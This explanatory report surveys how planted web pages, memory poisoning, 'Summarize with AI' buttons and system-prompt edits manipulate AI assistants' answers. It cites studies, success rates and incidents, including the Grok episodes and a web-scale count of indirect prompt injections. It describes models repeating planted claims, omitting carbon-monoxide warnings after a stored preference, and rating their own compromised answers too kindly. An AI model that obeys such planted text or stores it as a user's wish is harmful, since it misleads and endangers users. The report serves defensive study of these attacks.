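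Models can give repeated evidence too much weight even when they are able to recognise that it comes from the same source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that check medical claims against published papers, some of which reported the same clinical trial. The models gave those papers too much combined weight, though they could identify which ones belonged together when given that as a separate task. The paper also cites GroupQA, an experiment by Naphade (2026) in which paraphrases of one document could persuade models more than documents with different content.

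Telling a model to count each source only once can make it discard independent evidence. Shao and colleagues built artificial problems in which two sources each issued three reports. The prompt stated how closely reports from the same source depended on each other, so the correct answer could be calculated exactly. At dependence levels of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, three agreeing reports from one source counted as 3, 1.7, 1.3 and 1 independent reports. In 744 problems with zero dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction to count each source once every time. This moved their answers further from the correct probability, because they ignored reports that carried new information. Current models can apply such a rule, but on the web they would first have to work out which sources copied from others.

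### Partial shifts and the blind auditor

An attack that fails to win an endorsement can still affect an answer. In SearchGEO, a model judge also scored how far each answer had moved from the reference answer towards the planted goal, from 0 to 1. A neutral mention of the product scored about 0.25, and presenting it as a serious option with reservations scored about 0.5. The researchers then subtracted the score for the same model's clean answer to the same question. They called a difference of at least 0.3 without an endorsement a silent shift.

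Of the 2,973 manipulated cases without an endorsement, 183 (6.2%) contained a silent shift. The share was highest for sources citing one another, at 15.0%, followed by false authority at 9.6% and apparent agreement at 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never endorsed a planted claim, had eight silent shifts in 264 cases.

Some of these shifts are probably noise. Hidden instructions almost never succeeded, yet 2.5% of their failures also crossed the threshold, which suggests that about that share would cross it through ordinary variation in answers and scores. The average shift across all failed attacks was close to zero, so most failures had little or no effect, though in a minority the planted pages still shifted the answer.

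The researchers then had GPT-5.4-mini act as a blind auditor, which saw only the question and the answer and rated how credible the answer appeared, again from 0 to 1. Answers averaged 0.79 without an endorsement and 0.39 with one. The altered answers evidently contained some warning signs, and the researchers had told the auditor to look for things like overconfidence and unsupported claims.

On the consumer technology questions, each model rated its own answers by the same criteria as the blind auditor. The models were much less critical of answers that endorsed a planted claim, giving them an average of 0.61, while the auditor gave them 0.30. For the other answers, the two ratings were close, at 0.80 and 0.75. Asking a model to review its own answer would therefore catch fewer of these errors than asking a separate model.

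It is harder to say whether people would notice. The auditor was a model that had endorsed only 0.8% of the planted claims, so it may be unusually likely to flag unfamiliar brands. Someone who asks for a password manager because they don't know any has less reason to doubt the one the assistant recommends.

### SafeSearch

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) found much higher rates in an earlier test, *SafeSearch*. They wrote 300 test cases, 60 for each of five risks: advertising, bias, harmful advice, injected instructions and misinformation. They added one unreliable page to the end of a list of real Google results and tested 17 models, mostly in September 2025. When the models had to answer from a single search, the average attack success rate was 63%. Rates for individual models ranged from 18.4% for GPT-5 to 90.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. Without the added page, 0.81% of answers showed the harmful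 outcome.

As in SearchGEO, false claims worked better than injected instructions. In the single-search set-up, false claims succeeded in 73% of cases and instructions in 55%. The gap was wider for five models running as deep-research agents, where false claims succeeded in 57% of cases and instructions in about 11%.

The high rates partly reflect how Dong and colleagues chose their cases. They kept a case only if the planted page misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the same model behaved safely without the page. This left 60 of 318 misinformation drafts and 60 of 883 injected-instruction drafts. The scores therefore cover only questions on which the attack had already worked at least once. The planted pages were also about events after the models' training, so the models had little knowledge of their own to check them against.

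The rate also depended on the software around the model. GPT-4.1-mini's rate fell from 90.5% with one search to 77.8% when it could choose to search up to three times, and to 57.4% as a deep-research agent. When the researchers made it use every search it was allowed, the rate was 50% with three searches and 37% with nine. However, they inserted the unreliable page only in the first search, so every later search added clean material. On the real web, later searches could also return more planted pages.

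Dong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without planted claims, asking it 1,000 yes-or-no health questions with and without Google Search. Search changed 46 of the answers. In most of those cases, the model became more accepting of a risky or unproven treatment, often because of an anecdotal blog.

### How far do the rates carry over?

The models in SearchGEO did better than most of those in SafeSearch, but a later test suggests that the problem is not fading as models improve. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 120 shopping questions and a collection of about 72,000 real web pages, with 770 planted pages promoting invented brands. Searches returned only titles and addresses, so the models had to choose which pages to open.

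Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed planted brands in 30 to 52% of the cases where it saw them, depending on how the pages presented the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 33 to 48%. Both models are newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, which endorsed almost nothing in SearchGEO.

Several differences in design could explain this. Bi and colleagues asked only about products, whereas half of SearchGEO's questions concerned health and finance, the two areas with the lowest success rates. They also counted weak recommendations, such as calling a brand worth considering. And shoppers often ask for a list of options, where adding one more name changes the answer little. None of the tests isolates the effect of each difference, but together they show that a model with a 0% rate in one set-up isn't necessarily immune.

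Corroboration also has a smaller effect in this test. Bi and colleagues kept the number of planted pages the same and presented each false claim in three ways: as a bare assertion, as part of an ordinary guide or review, and with apparent support such as ratings and certificates. The ten models' average endorsement rates were 43%, 48% and 51%, respectively. Kimi K3 and MiniMax M3 endorsed the claims slightly less often with apparent support than with a bare assertion. However, the models became much worse at recognising the evidence as unreliable, and their average score for this fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. They obtained new, independent evidence about the planted brand in only about 2% of cases.

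In *SafeGEO* (2026), Wen, Liu and colleagues reported a still larger effect in 600 recommendation cases. Rewriting sellers' own pages made flawed products appear in the recommendations up to 83 percentage points more often. This was the largest increase they found among 22 rewriting methods, so it is not directly comparable with SearchGEO's averages.

Success rates depend heavily on the questions, the search software and the definition of success. Two findings were more consistent. False evidence succeeded more often than hidden or injected commands in both tests that compared them, and apparent support usually made a false claim more persuasive, though the size of the effect varied widely.

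All these experiments connected models to the researchers' own search software. Commercial assistants have their own rankings, filters and system prompts, so Dong and colleagues warn against reading their figures as the failure rate of deployed products. There is much less evidence from live products. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026, in which journalists invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations for a health bracelet. The investigation covered every step from getting the pages into search results to getting the product into the answers, but it involved only one product and gave no success rate.

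## Why are thinly covered subjects the easiest to falsify?

Nobody had written a genuine review of the Apollo-9 fitness tracker, so the only reviews available were fake. Similarly, a search for the award that the café owner in Tarnwick invented returns little besides the café's own blog, and no page denies the claim. The false date for the lighthouse is harder to pass off because a heritage register gives the real one.

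### Data voids

*Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018), written before chatbots could search the web, defined a data void as a search term for which relevant material is limited, missing or "deeply problematic". One example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Google and Bing both reported tens of thousands of results for it, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Golebiewski, who worked on Bing, and boyd, a Microsoft researcher, judged that a newcomer could fairly easily get a page into those first results. Few people would look further, since fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to the second page.

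A void can also appear suddenly. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, and people who had never heard of the town searched for it before reporters had established much. Users of Twitter and Reddit set out to link the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement. Within hours the claim had reached the first page of results and the search box's automatic suggestions. *Newsweek* ran a headline attributing the claim to far-right media, but the results page cut off the attribution.

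### When silence proves little

The earlier arithmetic for the lighthouse shows how much depends on competition. In that example each page was right 80% of the time, so a lone page giving 1702 made that date 80% likely. If three other authors have independently arrived at 1868, the same page leaves it at

$$\Pr[1702] = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2^3}{0.8 \times 0.2^3 + 0.2 \times 0.8^3} \approx 0.06$$

Nobody contradicts the award, but a careful reader might still wonder why only the café mentions it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the blog alone makes the award 80% likely to be real. If 90% of real awards are mentioned elsewhere, the lack of any other mention would cut that probability to about 29%. In a town as thinly covered as Tarnwick, perhaps only 10% are mentioned elsewhere, and the probability would fall only to 78%. True claims in a data void lack corroboration too, so a lack of corroboration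 is only weak evidence that a claim is false.

### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published false information on a thinly covered subject. A search optimisation specialist had told him that a single article could change what assistants tell people, which he found hard to believe. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he posted a ranking of technology journalists by their ability to eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that never took place. He invented some of the other contestants and had permission to name the rest.

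Germain said on On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews copied text almost word for word from his site. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may only have been slower to find the page.

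Some early answers included a warning that the ranking might be a joke. Germain then revised the page to sound more serious, and for a while the assistants dropped the warning. A warning that depends on a page's tone is weak protection because the page's author controls the tone.

The false answer lasted for weeks, by Germain's account, and changed after he contacted Google and published his report. When Gizmodo tried the question, the AI Overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. After further questions, it mentioned a "misinformation case" but did not name Germain. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking of famous reporters, then, when pressed, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source and linked to it. In late May the host of On Point asked Google live on air, and the answer described the idea as a "deliberate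 internet hoax" and cited Germain.

Publicity about one hoax did not stop another on a similar subject from working. Germain had also posted a ranking of traffic police by hula hoop skill. During an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, after the BBC report had appeared, the presenter searched for the ranking and the AI Overview described two of the invented officers by name. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google later amended its spam policies to mention attempts to manipulate AI answers and called the change a clarification of existing rules. Germain found someone else using the same trick that day.

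Golebiewski and boyd had seen something similar in web search. After a white supremacist murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015, news coverage filled the void around a phrase that had led him to racist websites, and white nationalists then moved to a new one. Golebiewski and boyd concluded that removing bad pages cannot close a void, because new pages can replace them until someone publishes reliable material on the subject.

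### What a written answer hides

Someone who searched for hot-dog-eating journalists on an ordinary results page would have seen that the best match was the winner's own website and that the links below it were about something else. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* that this odd mixture of blogs and fringe forums, with no reputable source, is itself a warning. An assistant turns the same results into a few fluent paragraphs, much like those it would write about a subject with many good sources. It may supply a link, but the reader has to open it and consider who wrote the page.

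Guerra and colleagues argued this without comparing how people react to the two formats. Sutherland Springs showed that results pages were not a strong safeguard either. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalled that search engines at the time never showed users the message "there is not enough information here", because their designers wanted them to return something.

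Before publishing any false pages, Guerra and colleagues asked ChatGPT about 23 of the subjects they had invented. ChatGPT denied the claim in 17 answers and connected the question to something real in the other six. Their main experiment tested what happens once a single false page exists.

### Fifty-six invented subjects

A team at New York University Abu Dhabi drafted 90 invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and kept 56 after review. One was that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. Another defined a made-up term, "algorithmic sanctuary zones". The researchers published a page for each claim on the open web: 20 on a well-established site (high visibility), 21 on new sites that Google had indexed (medium), and 15 on new sites that search engines had to discover (low).

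The Cornell Tech researchers who studied Reddit threads had ruled out planting text on the live web as unethical. Guerra and colleagues did plant text, but with safeguards. They used fictional people and organisations, gave no actionable medical advice, and avoided existing conspiracy theories. They dropped one health claim because it might have harmed someone who found the page. They didn't promote the pages, and they took them down afterwards. They also turned off the ChatGPT setting that lets OpenAI train on conversations, but AI companies' crawlers could still read the pages themselves, so copies may survive in training data.

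After 25 days the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and collected 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success for the attacker if it cited the planted page for its content (144 answers), used the content without a link (5), or only listed the link (7). Planted content or a link to it appeared in 156 answers, or 31%.

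| Site visibility | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High and medium together | 41 | 46% | 41% | 41% | 42% |

The overall figure depends on how many pages the researchers assigned to each level. It rises to 42.3% without the low-visibility pages, and would have fallen below 31% with more of them. Those pages probably failed because the assistants' searches never returned them, rather than because the models discounted them. Of the other 41 pages, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine answers.

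Results varied greatly by subject, even on the same site. A claim that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine answers about it, while a claim that governments use 5G towers to move people to the countryside appeared in none. Across the study, the rate was 49% for claims attached to recent events and 19% for questions that presupposed a conspiracy. Guerra and colleagues suspect that loaded questions make the models more cautious, but they did not test this. Differences between individual subjects accounted for nearly 37% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained.

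### How often did the answers carry a warning?

An answer that cited the page and then cast doubt on it still counted as a success, so the 31% is not an endorsement rate. Guerra and colleagues looked for hedges and warnings in the 149 answers that cited or used the planted content. They counted any expression of doubt near the claim, such as a remark that no official source had confirmed it. A model classified the answers first, and one of the researchers checked its work.

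Only 40 of the 149 answers (26.8%) carried a warning. The other 109, about 22% of all answers in the experiment, repeated the made-up information with no sign of doubt.

| Tone of question | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 of 18 | 3 of 14 | 4 of 18 | 16% |
| Excited | 4 of 21 | 5 of 18 | 5 of 16 | 25% |
| Sceptical | 5 of 17 | 7 of 13 | 6 of 14 | 41% |

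Sceptical questions made warnings more likely, and the difference between tones was statistically significant. Even so, most sceptical users who received planted content got no warning. Gemini gave warnings less often than the other two assistants.

### Can users protect themselves?

Tone had less effect on whether the planted content appeared at all. It was in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. Overall, it was in 33% of Gemini's answers and 30% of answers from each of the other two assistants. Differences this small could easily be chance.

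A study can also be too small to detect a real effect. Guerra and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests to see how large an effect the data could exclude. They found that no tone and no assistant doubled or halved the odds of success compared with the average for its group. For an answer with a 31% chance of containing planted content, doubling the odds would raise the chance to 47%, and halving them would lower it to 18%. The tests don't rule out smaller effects. They also compare each tone with the average, so two tones could differ from each other by more than either differs from the average. A sceptical question may help a little, but 56 subjects were too few to tell.

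Gemini's rate was twice ChatGPT's on the well-established site but a third of ChatGPT's on the medium-visibility sites. The statistical analysis estimated a single overall effect for each assistant, so these opposite differences largely cancelled out. With only about 20 subjects at each level, the differences justify a larger study but not switching assistants. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since the study.

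### Someone has to ask

Every question in the experiment contained the planted term or premise. Guerra and colleagues illustrate the attack with Ulvexa, an imaginary supplement for children. Their study covers a parent who asks whether Ulvexa is safe, but not one who asks which supplements are safe. They assume something has already prompted the user to ask about the planted subject, perhaps a post in a parents' forum, and they call this step priming.

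The 31% therefore applies only to people who have already heard of the subject, whether from the attacker or by chance. Suppose 10,000 people read the forum post and 1% of them then ask an assistant about Ulvexa. At the study's average rates, 31 of those 100 answers would contain planted content or a link to it, and about 22 would present the content without a warning. Someone promoting a café in a popular Reddit thread doesn't need to create interest first, because people already ask where to have lunch.

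Priming can also affect how people word their questions, and someone who repeats a promoter's vocabulary is more likely to get the promoter's page back. When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate rose from 31% to 39%.

An event can lead people to search for a subject before reliable sources cover it, as happened with Sutherland Springs. A new product or a little-known illness can have the same effect. Golebiewski and boyd also describe deliberate ways to prompt searches, such as mentioning a phrase on talk radio so that listeners will look it up. People who find a claim through their own search may trust it more, forgetting who suggested the search.

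Google and OpenAI made a similar point in reply to Germain, saying that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating journalist is. Gizmodo found little or no search interest in the subject. But Germain had also found assistants repeating a cannabis-gummy brand's false claim that its products had no side effects, and people have good reason to ask about side effects.

### Inventing a fact and overturning one

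The Abu Dhabi experiment measured how easily someone can insert a claim where no information exists, but not how easily someone can replace a fact that many reliable pages support. The researchers deliberately excluded well-covered subjects. They rejected the old medical term "hysteria", for example, because searches for it still returned plenty of authoritative material. They explain that a fair comparison would have to keep the topic constant, since success varied so much between topics. It would also mean publishing falsehoods about matters such as vaccines.

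One planted page attached a nonsensical claim about a nail company to the heavily reported Jeffrey Epstein case, and the planted content appeared in one of nine answers. That might mean heavy coverage makes planted content less likely to appear, but this was only one page, and no existing source contradicted its claim.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's hot-dog title with the same trick. She published a single article that described a later contest in Paris and put her in first place. The assistant she tested still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because several pages now repeated his claim, including the BBC article that exposed it.

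Most of the shopping and advice tests described earlier fall between the two cases. Password managers are a well-covered subject, but an assistant can recommend an invented one without getting any established fact wrong. Greshake and colleagues made Bing Chat deny Einstein's Nobel Prize, but they used a direct command on a 2023 system. The PoisonedRAG experiments made models give false answers to factual questions, but only in closed collections. None of these tests measured how often a current assistant, searching the live web, would abandon a well-documented fact because of a planted page.

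## What happens when the planted text stays in memory or in shared instructions?

Germain's hot-dog ranking could affect an answer only when a search returned a page that repeated it. Text in an assistant's memory or system prompt doesn't depend on a search, because the software adds it to the context automatically. A note in memory affects only one user's later conversations, so influencing many people requires getting a note into each of their assistants. A change to the system prompt reaches all of the assistant's users at once.

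Memory poisoning means getting an assistant to store an outsider's text as a lasting fact or preference of the user. Suppose a café owner plants text in a blog, and a visitor's assistant reads it and stores a note that the visitor likes the café by the lighthouse in Tarnwick. Months later the visitor asks where to take the children for lunch, and the assistant puts that café first, even if the owner has since deleted the blog.

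### Buttons that ask for more than a summary

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some companies had added a request that the assistant remember them favourably in later conversations.

Microsoft's security researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, legal services, marketing, business software and recipes, and one of them sold security products. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of advertising copy for the assistant to store.

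These figures count attempts, not how many people clicked or how many assistants saved a note, and a single prompt could be behind one button or thousands. The sample came from email, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Microsoft found that the effects varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in multiple cases behaviour reported earlier could no longer be reproduced. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells both an assistant and the security software it recommends for finding such links.

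The buttons have features of both direct and indirect injection. An outsider writes the text, but it reaches the model as the user's own message. Training a model to treat web pages only as information gives little protection, because the model is generally supposed to do what its user asks.

### How far does one note reach?

For a planted note to change a later answer, the assistant has to save it, bring it into the new conversation and then act on it:

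$$\Pr[\text{changed answer}] = \Pr[\text{saved}] \times \Pr[\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}] \times \Pr[\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved}]$$

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured each of these steps on six models. They planted false notes about the user in documents such as news articles and legal filings, then opened new conversations without the document. When the new conversation was on a related subject, the software retrieved the note 90 to 95% of the time, and models that received the note reflected it in their answers 42 to 85% of the time. On unrelated subjects, these rates fell to 3 to 8% and 0 to 6%, respectively. A note about the café would therefore probably affect answers about lunch but not about the age of the lighthouse.

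GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the planted notes about preferences, beliefs and behaviour. Multiplying this by its other two rates for related subjects, 92% and 54%, gives about 50%. But the researchers had optimised the planted text to get notes saved. A simpler version from earlier work succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5, which would reduce the overall figure to about 2%. The simpler version did much better on some other models, reaching 79% on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

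Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. So the problem exists outside the laboratory, but these are not typical success rates, because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked.

A note about style can affect many more answers than a note about one subject. Cahyono (2026) tested this in *Remembered as Brief* with 100 everyday questions on topics such as health, money and safety. Each model first summarised a local news article and wrote notes about the user. In one version, the article contained a visible line, addressed to AI assistants, claiming that the user wanted very short answers without warnings. The model then answered an unrelated question with its notes in the context. Two other models judged whether the answer left out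 anything critical.

| Model | Saved a preference for short answers | Critical omissions, ordinary article | Critical omissions, article with planted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 100% | 21% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 7% | 84% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 65% | 11% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 4% | 3% |

The 65% for GLM-5.3 Flash overstates the effect of the planted line, because the user had asked for a two-line summary and the model also noted a preference for brevity after 45% of the ordinary articles. The part about warnings appeared in 56% of its notes after the altered articles and in none after the ordinary ones.

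One user with an attached garage asked how to keep a petrol generator out of the rain. With only the ordinary facts in memory, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite began by warning against running it indoors or in the garage, where carbon monoxide can kill. With the planted preference, it answered in five words that the generator could go under an eave or awning. That answer contained no false statement and gave no sign that anything was missing. Among the three models that the planted line affected, 97 to 100% of the answers with critical omissions likewise gave no sign of them.

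The planted preference also led models to make choices for users that depended on the users' own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. DeepSeek V4 Pro picked an option without explaining the trade-off in 95% of these answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in 80%. Neither model did this with neutral notes.

Pulipaka and colleagues found almost no effect on unrelated subjects, which is compatible with Cahyono's result. A preference for short answers applies to any question, unlike a brand preference, which applies only to shopping. Cahyono also put all the notes in the context every time, whereas Pulipaka and colleagues used software to select the relevant ones.

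Cahyono's set-up required the models to write notes after every session, which real assistants may not do. All five models were also inexpensive ones. The study didn't show that the omissions lead to worse decisions. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20 to 23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of which notes the answering model had. However, a person who had never heard of carbon monoxide poisoning couldn't fill the gaps from their own knowledge, as Luna could.

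### Why is a stored preference hard to trace?

A user who finds an unfamiliar note in an assistant's memory has little reason to suspect an outsider, since the assistant writes most notes without being told to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found almost the same share, 4.6%, among 7,051 memory updates.

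The notes in Cahyono's experiment also didn't record their source, so a preference from a web page looked just like one the user had stated. It also had nearly the same effect. When the planted line mentioned only short, simple answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite left out critical information 65% of the time, compared with 64% when the preference came from the user. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 24% and 23%. A reader therefore can't tell from the change in the answers whether the preference came from the user or a web page.

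Tracing is even harder after a delay, because the user may have clicked a button weeks before asking for a recommendation and may see nothing that connects the two. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving memories more freely helps AI agents with long tasks, but also gives planted text more ways in.

Most assistants let users view and delete stored memories, and Microsoft advises removing any that look unfamiliar. This works best when each memory is a separate entry, because deleting the café note stops the assistant from using it again. Deletion doesn't correct advice the user has already followed.

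ChatGPT's memory summary may also leave out some of what the assistant can draw on, according to OpenAI's help page. Users can correct the summary or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again, but the second option leaves the original source in place. Another option deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and turns memory off, but keeps past chats. A user who wants to remove planted text completely may therefore have to find and delete the conversation it came from. ChatGPT can also list the saved memories, past chats and files behind an answer, which can help users trace a strange recommendation to its source.

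Every affected user has to remove the saved note separately. Suppose 100,000 people click a company's button and 10% of their assistants save the note. If each of those 10,000 people later asks five relevant questions and the note changes half of the answers, that makes 25,000 changed answers. Removing the button prevents new notes but leaves the 10,000 existing ones in place. The company that runs the assistant could search for them centrally, if it can tell them apart from users' genuine preferences.

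### An instruction for everyone

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to posts on the social network X. A single system prompt governs those replies, so changing it can affect users who haven't clicked anything. According to Fortune (2025), an employee added an instruction in February 2025 to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the line after users, who could read the system prompt, noticed it. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation.

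A more conspicuous change followed on 14 May. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about other things, such as baseball or the renaming of a streaming service.

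Users noticed within hours because the replies were so out of place, and many posted screenshots. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) describes how the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about the same subject. Chatbot answers normally vary, so Golbeck took the near-identical points in different replies as a sign that someone had written the response in advance. CNBC reproduced the behaviour from several accounts, which ruled out a fault in one user's memory or conversation.

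The Associated Press reported that fixes came the same day and that the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday, 15 May. That evening, xAI said the change had bypassed its existing review process, but did not name the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

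### Sixteen hours in July

These measures did not prevent a worse incident two months later. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed Grok's published instructions to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic messages. Members of the US Congress stated in a letter to xAI that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

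xAI blamed a different change. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), said that a software update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. They told Grok to be blunt even if it offended people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to keep its replies engaging. As a result, Grok gave priority to earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over its other instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The company then removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

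xAI had promised to publish Grok's system prompts, but this did not expose the problem in advance. Simon Willison, a software developer, searched the history of the published prompts and could not find the wording about offending people that xAI blamed. xAI was copying its prompts to the public site by hand, so the published version could differ from the one in use. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the published history whether the old instructions, the new one about political incorrectness, or both had caused the posts.

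Some effects of the faulty instructions then returned through web search. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), when users asked a newer version of Grok for its surname, it searched the web, found a viral meme about the July posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had removed the instructions, but pages describing their effects were still online. It changed the system prompt again to tell Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of earlier versions, Musk or xAI.

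### Who changed the instructions?

xAI said that someone who bypassed its review process caused the May incident and that its own update caused the July one. Neither was an injection by an outsider, although the July instructions gave outsiders more influence by making Grok follow the posts around it. Someone who can edit the system prompt doesn't have to get past the assistant's defences against instructions from outsiders.

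An operator can also change an assistant's answers deliberately and with full authority. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the *Times* asked Grok 41 political questions under xAI's successive system prompts. By 11 July 2025, the prompt changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions right, mainly on government and the economy. But the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved left, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers.

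A gradual slant of this kind is harder to notice than a remark about South Africa in a reply about baseball. Users who compare answers will find that the answers agree, because they all come from the same prompt. The *Times* found the shift by comparing current answers with those from the older prompts.

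## How common is this on the web, and who is doing it?

xAI's staff could rewrite Grok's instructions themselves. Outsiders have to publish text and hope that an assistant reads it. Researchers and journalists ran most of the published tests, which show what planted text can do but not how often people plant it in earnest. Two large searches of the web supply part of the answer.

### Eight pages per million

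Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web pages from 24.8 million websites for 3,963 phrases typical of injections (*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 2026). The pages made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The search found 27,860 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and code samples that only discuss injections, mostly by judging groups of similar matches together.

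That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. The pages belonged to only 285 websites, an average of 34 pages each, so the number of people involved is much smaller than the number of pages. One instruction, with small variations, appeared on 1,463 pages across two websites.

Most of these injections had been online for some time. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive and found injections in 93% of the copies from three months earlier and 66% of those from a year earlier.

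Website operators placed 81% of the injections. Another 18% were in material that others supply to a site, such as job advertisements, and 2% were in comments and other user posts. This last group, which would include a planted comment in a forum thread about lunch in Tarnwick, covered 127 pages, or about one in ten million.

### What are the instructions for?

To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet. An injection could have more than one purpose, so the shares for each purpose add up to more than 100%.

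| Apparent purpose | Injections | Share of 15,387 | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by demanding meaningless output | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
| Forbid the use of personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Make AI bots reveal themselves | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Override the task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
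| Extract confidential data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

Much of the disruption looks like protest, although Khodayari and colleagues classify it as offensive. Of the 2,042 websites in the combined collection, 1,864 tried to disrupt AI systems and 1,795 tried to keep their content from being used, so at least 1,617 did both. The owners of those sites seem to object to companies collecting their pages, and their instructions to produce nonsense affect only machines that read the pages anyway.

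Promotion is the purpose closest to the café owner's. Of the 1,521 promotional injections, 502 are demands for a positive review, 48 favour a job applicant, and 541 are instructions from a single website to treat its pages as the authority on their subject. Even if all of them had come from Common Crawl, they would have appeared on about one page in a million.

### Do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 different injections and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them. The models ranged from a very small Qwen model to GPT-5.4. Each model received each page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers checked every output by hand.

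| Form in which the model received the page | Followed the injection | Failed to produce a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML, the page's underlying code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Everything the server sent | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The most quoted result is that small models followed 8% of the injections in plain text. The other groups of models followed 2.4 to 3.4%. The paper contrasts the 8% with the 0.2 to 1.1% for pages that kept their structure, but that lower range covers all 13 models, so the fair comparison is with 3.9%, the plain-text rate for all 13.

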